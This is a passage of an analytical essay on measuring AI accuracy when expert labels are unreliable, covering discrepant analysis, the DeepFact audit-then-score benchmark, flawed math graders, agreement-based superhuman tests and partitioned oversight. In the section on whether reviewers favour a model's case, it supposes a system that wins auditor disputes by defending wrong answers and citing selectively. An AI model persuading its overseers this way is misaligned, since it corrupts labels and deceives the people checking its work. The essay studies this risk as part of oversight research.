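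The FDA gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test then resolves the nine disagreements, eight of them in favour of the new test, and the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. The new test is actually right for 212 patients, or 96.4%, so the original figure was closer. The error is worse for patients who have the disease. The new test appears to catch 98% of them but really catches 86%, because both tests missed six patients, who were not retested because the two results agreed.

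Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method "profoundly flawed and unscientific" because the new test's own results help determine who is counted as having the disease. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the method is typically not recommended.

AI researchers sometimes do much the same thing. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of language models re-label 640 examples from four datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source. Two experts reviewed the examples on which the models contradicted the original label. Where the models and the label agreed, the researchers kept the label without a check. The following scores for the models' combined answers follow from the reported rates of disagreement and label error:

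| Dataset | Against original labels | After expert review | If coin flips had settled the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 66% | 87% | 83% |
| Fact verification | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| Paraphrases | 78% | 84% | 89% |

In three of the four datasets, the experts sided with the models in fewer than half of the disputes, so settling them by coin flip would have raised the score at least as much. The review is good evidence that many labels were wrong (at least 6% to 21% of those sampled, if the experts were right), but much weaker evidence about how accurate the models are.

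*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) handled the same problem more carefully. A review of GPT-4o's 31 apparent errors attributed 13 to annotator mistakes, and correcting those would have raised the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. The study calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the answers on which the model and the annotators agreed. But it also speculates that shared errors are very rare, which seems optimistic.

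### Checking agreements and hiding the source

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example with 1,000 questions, 60 of the 920 agreed answers are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain six or seven errors. The experimenter scales up the share of agreed answers found to be right and adds the disputes that the scheme won:

(920 × 0.935 + 40) / 1,000 = 90%

Reviewing 100 agreements would give an estimate of the scheme's accuracy on these questions to within about four percentage points, and reviewing 300 would narrow that to about two. The reviewer has to be considerably more reliable than the original labels, because someone who read the same misleading textbook would approve the shared errors again. A small sample reviewed thoroughly is therefore probably better than a large one reviewed quickly.

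Experimenters should also hide who gave which answer. Otherwise, a reviewer may defer to a famous colleague, defend their own earlier answer or trust a machine too much. Nahum and colleagues did this well by having experts answer the examples afresh, in random order, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. When the review includes questions on which the original answers agreed, answering afresh also hides which ones they are. If reviewers instead had to choose between two answers, they could easily recognise these questions because there would be only one answer to show.

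*OMIBench* combined both precautions. Each week, senior reviewers re-examined a random 5% of the annotated or revised items without knowing who had annotated them.

Even when reviewers can't see a model's answers, the model can influence the labels by determining which questions are reviewed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers in text, oversampled cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with existing labels, had people re-label them, and then tested Claude on the result. The first annotators couldn't see Claude's answers, people decided the final labels, and the tests included other models. The paper still advises caution in interpreting Claude's scores.

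### The DeepFact audit

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark around reviewers who compare written evidence. Their procedure, called audit-then-score, starts with a label and a rationale for each claim in a set of AI-written research reports. An AI agent checks the claims and, wherever it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label only if the agent's evidence or reasoning is stronger. The agent is then scored against the revised labels.

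The auditors were the same PhD-level specialists who had first labelled the claims alone. They did three rounds of audits, each with a stronger agent. Accuracy on the 143 hidden claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9%.

More votes would have helped much less than auditing. If three specialists were each 60.8% accurate and made independent errors, their majority would be right only 66% of the time. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the project, suggests that audits worked better because auditors can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases, while experts who start from scratch have to find and interpret the evidence themselves.

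Huang and colleagues also report how often the experts and the agent corrected or misled each other. The percentages match the first audit round, and with 143 claims they correspond to these counts:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
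| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |

The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the experts and the agent had got wrong. Discrepant analysis has the same weakness, and here the hidden claims make it measurable. The agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. It would have scored 56% against the experts' original labels and 81% against the audited ones. So the audit made the labels much more accurate but left the agent's score eight points too high. The same bias could favour the verifier that Huang and colleagues built, since versions of it were the challengers in the second and third rounds.

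The audits were fairly cheap. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, and on the main test set the time divided up as follows:

| | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

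The first audit produced about two-thirds of the improvement and cost a third as much as the original labelling. Later audits took less time, partly because there were fewer disputes and partly because the experts already knew the reports.

Huang and colleagues then replayed the process on paper to see what would have happened if the experts had audited only a random share of the disputes:

| Disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
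|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| All | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three-quarters of the disputes gives nearly the same final accuracy as auditing all of them, because a wrong label that escapes one audit can come up again in the next. The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a human auditor and an AI auditor agreed. This raised accuracy by about two points in the second round and lowered it by 0.7 of a point, or one claim, in the third, so it made no clear difference.

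Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so these percentages don't measure the experts' accuracy on ordinary claims. Rejecting all 143 would have given a score of 84%. If the experts working alone accepted 90% of the 23 true claims, they must have caught about 55% of the planted errors. At those rates, they would have been about 81% accurate on the ordinary test claims, 27% of which were unsupported according to the final labels. If they were instead equally good at recognising true and false claims, their accuracy on the ordinary claims would be 61%, the same as on the hidden ones.

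The mix of claims also makes the improvement harder to interpret. An expert who simply became more suspicious after seeing the agents' objections would have scored better on the hidden claims but might have started rejecting true claims elsewhere. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, since rejecting every claim would score below 90.9%. Separate results for the 23 true claims would help, although 23 is a small sample.

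A planted error may also be unusually easy to settle once someone finds the right source. Audits might improve labels less on claims where both sides can cite respectable papers.

### Whether reviewers favour a model's case

An auditor who reads a confident, well-referenced case from a capable model may accept it too readily. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) tested this with non-experts who knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. In one of their studies, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

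In the other study, 192 participants answered two-option questions on which the model was 75% accurate. Half of them read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. It may have made some participants doubt the model when it was right, and the model was right three times as often as it was wrong.

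In DeepFact, a correct expert faced a wrong agent on 23 of the hidden claims and gave way on four of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The rate across all the hidden claims looks more reassuring, at only 2.8%, but it includes the claims on which the agent was right or the expert was already wrong. Those were most of the claims, and a wrong agent could not have misled a correct expert on any of them.

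The experts did distinguish good challenges from bad ones, accepting 32 of the 40 correct challenges (80%) and 17% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 80%, whereas accepting every challenge would have given them the agent's 73%. Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to beat deferring to the model, and the audit did so on these claims. The experts' earlier work probably explains part of this result, since those who had already found the right answer often had the evidence to defend it.

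The 17% also comes from the weakest of the three agents. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more convincing. Not knowing how good each agent was should have limited the experts' automatic trust, but they did know which case was the agent's and which was their own.

More importantly, none of these agents was trying to deceive anyone. When an agent searches honestly and gets a claim wrong, it has probably missed or misread a paper, and an expert who checks the citation can often find the mistake. With planted errors, the agent presumably overlooked the error, so an expert who had already found it could easily reject the agent's case. A system trying to win would choose the wrong answers that are easiest to defend, cite only the studies that support them, and leave out anything that would reveal they were wrong.

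This could happen without any developer intending it. If developers train a system on labels that it can change by persuading an auditor, the system earns a reward for every wrong answer the auditor accepts. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues in which AI consultants argued for either the right or the wrong answer. As the consultants got stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

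Huang and colleagues' hidden claims would allow a direct test with real specialists. An agent could argue for the wrong verdict on some of the claims, and the researchers could count how many specialists who had initially been right changed their minds.

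## When a decomposed answer is right and the panel is wrong

When a scheme and an expert panel answer the same yes-or-no question, there are four possibilities:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme right | Counts as correct, rightly | Counts as an error, wrongly |
| Scheme wrong | Counts as an error, rightly | Counts as correct, wrongly |

The score is misleading only where the panel is wrong, but there it is misleading every time. (With more than two options, the scheme and the panel can give different wrong answers, and the score then rightly counts an error.)

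The two wrong entries shift the score in opposite directions. The score understates the scheme's true accuracy if the scheme is right on more than half of the questions the panel gets wrong, and overstates it if the scheme is right on fewer than half. When the scheme's errors are independent of the panel's, any scheme that does better than chance scores below its true accuracy.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one language model's answers to four-option exam questions as the key for marking other models. Each key tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied it and understate the accuracy of better ones. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a key would overstate the accuracy only of models that score below 25%, the rate expected from guessing. But when two models were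 both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A human panel's errors may overlap less with a model's, but if they overlap at all, the panel's labels will tend to favor weak schemes at the expense of strong ones.

### How a scheme can get ahead of an expert

A specialist who has an hour for a claim can read a few papers closely. A decomposition scheme can search more widely and check more details. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, handles a claim from a research report in five steps:

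1. It reads the whole report to find out what the claim refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries, aimed at different parts of the literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a language model summarises them.
4. It puts follow-up questions to each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can do one more round of searches. Otherwise it gives a verdict and a written rationale.

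One example is the claim that no randomised trial published before 2020 found that a certain drug shortens hospital stays. The queries might cover the drug's brand names, or trials that recorded length of stay only as a secondary result, with a follow-up question about how long each group in a trial stayed in hospital. Abstracts often omit secondary results, so an expert who had time to read only abstracts could miss the one trial that refutes the claim.

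With GPT-4.1, the verifier processes about half a million tokens per claim, or nearly 400,000 words, at a cost of $1.16. Some of that text is repeated, but no specialist would read a tenth of it to check one sentence.

More searching doesn't guarantee better answers. GPT-Researcher, a competing agent, scored 69.1% on the DeepFact benchmark at its normal search depth and 68.3% at a greater depth that cost over 50% more. Four older programs, which checked small facts against snippets from search results, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 60% of the claims were supported, so labeling every claim "supported" would have done at least as well as those four programs.

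DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4%. The audits described earlier may have favoured it, but probably not by enough to explain its 14-point lead. Huang and colleagues attribute the lead to its follow-up questions about details. Consistent with this, the verifier's accuracy fell to 76.3% when it checked related claims in groups of ten to save money.

### Why disagreement doesn't show who is better

Suppose a panel is 90% accurate and a scheme is 80% accurate, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the scheme is right only 31% of the time. If the scheme were 95% accurate, it would be right in 68% of the disagreements. So disagreements alone can't show that the scheme is better than the panel, because which one is more likely to be right when they disagree depends on which is more accurate.

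Finding out who won the disputes does help. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute equally to the two accuracies, so

*a* − *q* = (share of questions only the scheme gets right) − (share only the panel gets right)

The scheme is more accurate than the panel exactly when it is right more often than the panel on the questions where they disagree, however much their errors overlap. Reviewing only those questions gives a biased estimate of the scheme's accuracy, as in discrepant analysis, but it is a fair test of whether the scheme is more accurate than the panel, provided the reviewers are reliable and neutral.

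Models have a mixed record on this test. When the models that Nahum and colleagues tested disagreed with the original label, the label was usually right in three of four datasets. But when the models' confidence in a different label was above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, the annotators were at fault in only 10 of the 35 cases that had been counted as errors made by the model o3-mini.

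Some disputed questions have no single right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders and found that the models agreed with a coder much less often on texts that divided the humans. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from ambiguous texts or instructions. A scheme's disagreement with the panel on such questions isn't enough to show that either is wrong.

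When ten models contradict the panel, the panel may still be right, because the models can share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors. Ten runs of a scheme built on a single model would probably give even less information than ten different models.

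### The external audits of DeepFact's verifier

Huang and colleagues also ran their verifier on three older datasets and reviewed cases where it contradicted the labels. After the review, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers.

| | SciFact | Factcheck-Bench | ExpertQA |
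|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 188 | 200 | 200 |
| Disputes | 29 | 36 | 90 |
| Who reviewed them | Subject experts | The study's authors | Subject experts, on a sample of 30 |
| Did reviewers know which answer was whose? | Not for 17 of the 29 | No, according to the study's methods | No |
| Did they check agreements? | No | No | No |

In the SciFact review, reviewers first checked whether each disputed label was supported by its abstract, and in 12 of the 29 disputes it wasn't. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's case with the verifier's without knowing which was which. They sided with the original label in six, with the verifier in four, and couldn't settle the remaining seven.

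To reach 94.7%, Huang and colleagues credited the verifier with all 12 mismatches and with 40% of the 17 blind cases, including the unsettled ones. Other assumptions give lower figures:

| Treatment of the 29 disputes | Claims correct, of 188 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 159 | 84.6% |
| Credit only the four blind wins | 163 | 86.7% |
| Assume the verifier won 40% of all disputes | about 171 | 91% |
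| Published estimate | 178 | 94.7% |

Most of the rise therefore depends on the 12 mismatches. At least one is a convincing case of a right answer that the dataset marked wrong. The claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" was labeled "true". The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but about twice the odds of the disease for carriers of one rare mutation. That estimate was imprecise, but other genetic research supports the link. The verifier's answer was "false", and the reviewers agreed with it.

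A mismatch doesn't always mean the verifier is right. It shows that the label lacks support, but a claim can be true even when the evidence paired with it is poor. SciFact's labels record what a particular abstract implies, while the verifier assesses the whole literature, so the two can differ without either being mistaken. In one dispute, the label was based on a study that found no increase in serious cardiovascular events among adults taking ADHD medication. The verifier cited newer research, with longer follow-up, that linked the drugs to a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The label may have been right when the dataset came out, and it may still be right, since the newer research covers a broader range of conditions.

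Nobody reviewed the 159 claims on which the verifier and SciFact agreed. If both were wrong on 5% of these claims, the published estimate would fall from 94.7% to about 90%.

The Factcheck-Bench figure is harder to interpret. The verifier's developers judged the disputes themselves, and attributed 32 of the 36 to probable faults in the labels. Crediting the verifier with all 32 would make it 98% accurate, but the published 93.0% corresponds to crediting it with 22. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, though some of the 32 involved subjective or ambiguous claims that may have no right answer.

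Some of the disputes are easy to settle. For example, the dataset accepted the claim that people saw the US Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision as a setback for gun rights supporters, although the court had struck down a restriction on carrying guns. Other disputes are debatable, such as the one over the claim that "Lawson was first established in 1975", which the dataset also accepted. The date is correct for the Japanese convenience store company, but the verifier rejected the claim because the brand began as an American dairy store in 1939, and the reviewers agreed with the verifier.

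On ExpertQA, which contains chatbot answers to experts' questions, the reviewers preferred the verifier's verdict in 28 of 30 cases. If that rate held for all the disputes that reviewers could check, the verifier's accuracy would rise from 55% to about 97%, and nearly two in five of the labels would be wrong. That seems high for labels of "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect". The labels may be that bad, but the reviewers could use search engines and AI tools, so they might have found the same sources as the verifier or picked up the same mistakes.

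The audits show that the verifier was sometimes right where the dataset was wrong, but they don't establish that it was 95% accurate. On the SciFact disputes that experts settled blind, the experts sided with the dataset slightly more often than with the verifier.

### A wrong grader or a wrong reference answer

A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong even when the reference answer is right. In mathematics, the same answer can take many forms, so researchers often use a language model to decide whether a free-text answer matches the reference. If the model misses a match, the error comes from the grading, and consulting more experts about the reference answer won't fix it.

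In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in Omni-MATH-2, their cleaned version of an olympiad problem set. They had Omni-Judge, which came with the original dataset, and the stronger GPT-5 mini mark the same answers. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. Two mathematicians from the research team examined 100 of these disputes and set aside those that involved a faulty question or reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the remaining 84 (96.4%), usually because it hadn't recognised that two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it had been simplified.

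The choice of judge changed which model came first. Omni-Judge scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 87.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 83.4%, while GPT-5 mini scored Kimi at 86.9% and Gemini at 89.9%.

The mathematicians also found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers among the 100 disputes. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is five times 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition for such pairs, and the mathematicians confirmed, with help from several AI models, that it was correct and complete. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct.

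A better judge can make this second problem worse. In the 14 disputes with a faulty question or reference answer, GPT-5 mini gave the wrong mark nine times and Omni-Judge five times. Omni-Judge accepted the general solution above, but for the wrong reasons.

The 96.4% doesn't measure how often the judges were wrong when they agreed. On a separate set of 61 problems whose original versions included an image, GPT-5 replied 28 times that it lacked the information to answer, and the researchers confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A review of disputes between the judges would have missed nearly all of these errors.

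### A test that uses only agreement

Xu and colleagues try to show that a system is more accurate than the average expert without knowing any true answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average expert could have and the lowest the system could have. The system passes their test for superhuman accuracy if its minimum is above the average expert's maximum.

The experts' maximum is the square root of their mean pairwise agreement, where the mean also counts each expert's perfect agreement with themselves. With three experts and 80% agreement between every two, there are nine pairings in all. Three are experts paired with themselves and six are pairs of different experts, counted in both orders:

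√((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.80) / 9) = √0.867 = 0.931

So the average expert is at most 93.1% accurate. This assumes that one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Then two experts with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both right on at least *p*₁*p*₂ of the questions, and they must agree whenever both are right. The assumption is usually safe, because experts tend to find the same questions easy.

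Leaving out the self-pairings gives a lower figure, √0.80 or 89.4%, which Xu and colleagues use as an approximation when calculating their confidence in a result. With few experts, average accuracy can exceed this figure. For example, a perfect expert and one who is right 80% of the time agree on 80% of questions, but their average accuracy is 90%.

For a small panel, the earlier 90% limit for two experts who disagree on 20% of questions is more useful than the square-root formula. It requires no assumption about how errors are related, and it also holds for three experts if every pair disagrees that often. At 80% agreement, the square-root formula gives a tighter limit only for panels of more than 20 experts.

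The system's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel's combined label, such as a majority vote. This requires a second assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, this means the system must be right on at least half of the questions the panel gets wrong.

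A scheme that has learned the panel's mistakes fails this condition. Suppose three experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They are unanimous on 70, getting 50 right and 20 wrong. They split two to one on the other 30, and the majority is right on 15 of those. Every pair agrees on 80 questions, and both the average expert and the majority are 65% accurate. Suppose a scheme gives the majority's answer on 94 questions and the opposite answer on six that the majority got right. It is only 59% accurate, but it matches the combined label 94% of the time. This is above the 93.1% limit, so the scheme would count as better than the average expert under the test.

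The A/B-test practitioners described earlier are close to a real example. A program that copied their majority vote would match the combined label every time and pass, but its true accuracy would be 48%.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two simple tasks with known answers, in which people and models picked the most common colour or shape in an image. Both held, but only narrowly for the weaker model on the shape task. That model was right on 57.9% of the images where the human label was wrong.

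They then applied the test to language tasks without known answers. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average annotator's maximum was 90.4% and the best model matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. They were over 99.9% confident that this model was superhuman. That figure accounts for the limited number of test sentences, but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. The second assumption is doubtful here, because models built for SNLI learn from labels that people produced in much the same way as the test labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions, and an experimenter could also use that set to compare the system and the experts directly.

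### Waiting for the outcome

The clearest evidence about which side was right comes from events that neither side controls. If the scheme predicts a rate cut in March and the panel doesn't, the central bank's decision will show which was right, and any misconceptions the scheme and the panel share will count against both.

This takes many forecasts, though. Suppose a scheme is right in 60% of its yes-or-no disputes with a panel. An experimenter needs about 200 disputes to have an 80% chance of telling this from an even split. If the scheme and the panel disagree on a fifth of questions, 200 disputes require about 1,000 forecasts. The forecasts should also concern fairly separate events, since a single economic shock could make one side look right on dozens of related questions.

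Waiting is less useful for claims about what the literature shows, because the evidence already exists. Waiting can help when the question is about the world and the papers conflict or don't address it. Huang and colleagues note that their verifier can't run experiments, so a new trial could show that the verifier, the panel and the published studies were all wrong about a drug.

### Checking one alleged error

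A reader can confirm in a minute, without solving the olympiad problem, that (9, 2) works and is missing from the reference answer's list of solutions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation method based on errors that people can check in this way.

In their method, one model writes a question and another answers it. The first can then allege a specific error, such as a counterexample or a faulty step in a proof, and the two may debate it. Other models vote on whether the allegation is correct. If they disagree, a person decides by looking only at the alleged error. An answer counts as correct if no allegation against it succeeds.

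Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, 352 mathematics questions and 2,464 answers, using about 90 hours of human work. The models evidently found it much easier to spot errors than to avoid them. Their accuracy as answerers ranged from 16% to 99%, but their accuracy as critics was between 88% and 96% when a stronger model's judgments were treated as correct.

If a demonstrated error holds up, the answer is wrong, however many experts endorsed it. An answer with no demonstrated error may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed something. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate for leading models is only partly reassuring, because models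 that shared an error would not have contradicted each other.

The method works very well for some claims about research, such as the claim that no trial before 2020 found shorter stays. If the panel accepts that claim and the scheme produces a trial that did find shorter stays, a reviewer only has to check that trial. If the panel rejects the claim and the scheme accepts it, the panel should be able to name a trial that contradicts it. If it can't, the scheme is probably right, but there might still be a relevant trial that nobody has found.

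Checking a forecast can expose a misquoted inflation figure, but it can't show whether the forecast will come true. The researchers tested the method only on mathematics and warn against using it where errors leave no checkable evidence. That probably rules out using it for most disputes about which checkout page people will prefer.

### Asking specialists only to rule things out

Some questions span so many fields that no expert can answer them, but a specialist may still be able to rule out an answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but is sure the problem isn't cardiovascular.

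Their procedure needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one field. For each question, the experimenter picks an option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is the answer. A "yes" provides an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. If there are *k* options and *v* is the share of questions on which the scheme avoids the excluded option, the scheme's accuracy is estimated as

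*a* = (*k* − 1)*v* − (*k* − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist excluded. A scheme that chooses the excluded option on 5% of questions is therefore wrong on about 15%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

Each exclusion carries less information than an ordinary label. If a scheme is 85% accurate on questions with four options, an experimenter needs about 3.4 times as many exclusions as ordinary labels to estimate that accuracy equally precisely. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the ratio is 71.

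Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimated accuracy more than they would in ordinary scoring. If 2% of exclusions wrongly rule out the correct option, the estimate in the four-option example falls from 85% to about 80%, whereas ordinary labels with a 2% error rate would lower it to about 83%. The method is worthwhile only if specialists are considerably more reliable at excluding options in their own fields than at answering the whole question. This is plausible, but Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' responses from known answers, so their experiments don't test it.

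The procedure could help with questions whose possible answers belong to different specialities, such as the cause of an unexplained illness. It doesn't suit a yes-or-no forecast, where excluding one option means choosing the other.

For products, Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to find the source of a bug, by asking the engineers responsible for each component whether the fault could be theirs. Engineers may be too quick to clear their own work, so it would be wise to include some past bugs whose cause is known. The method can't choose between two versions of a checkout page, because neither version belongs to a particular speciality. To find out whether the scheme or its own designers picked the better page, the company should show both versions to customers.
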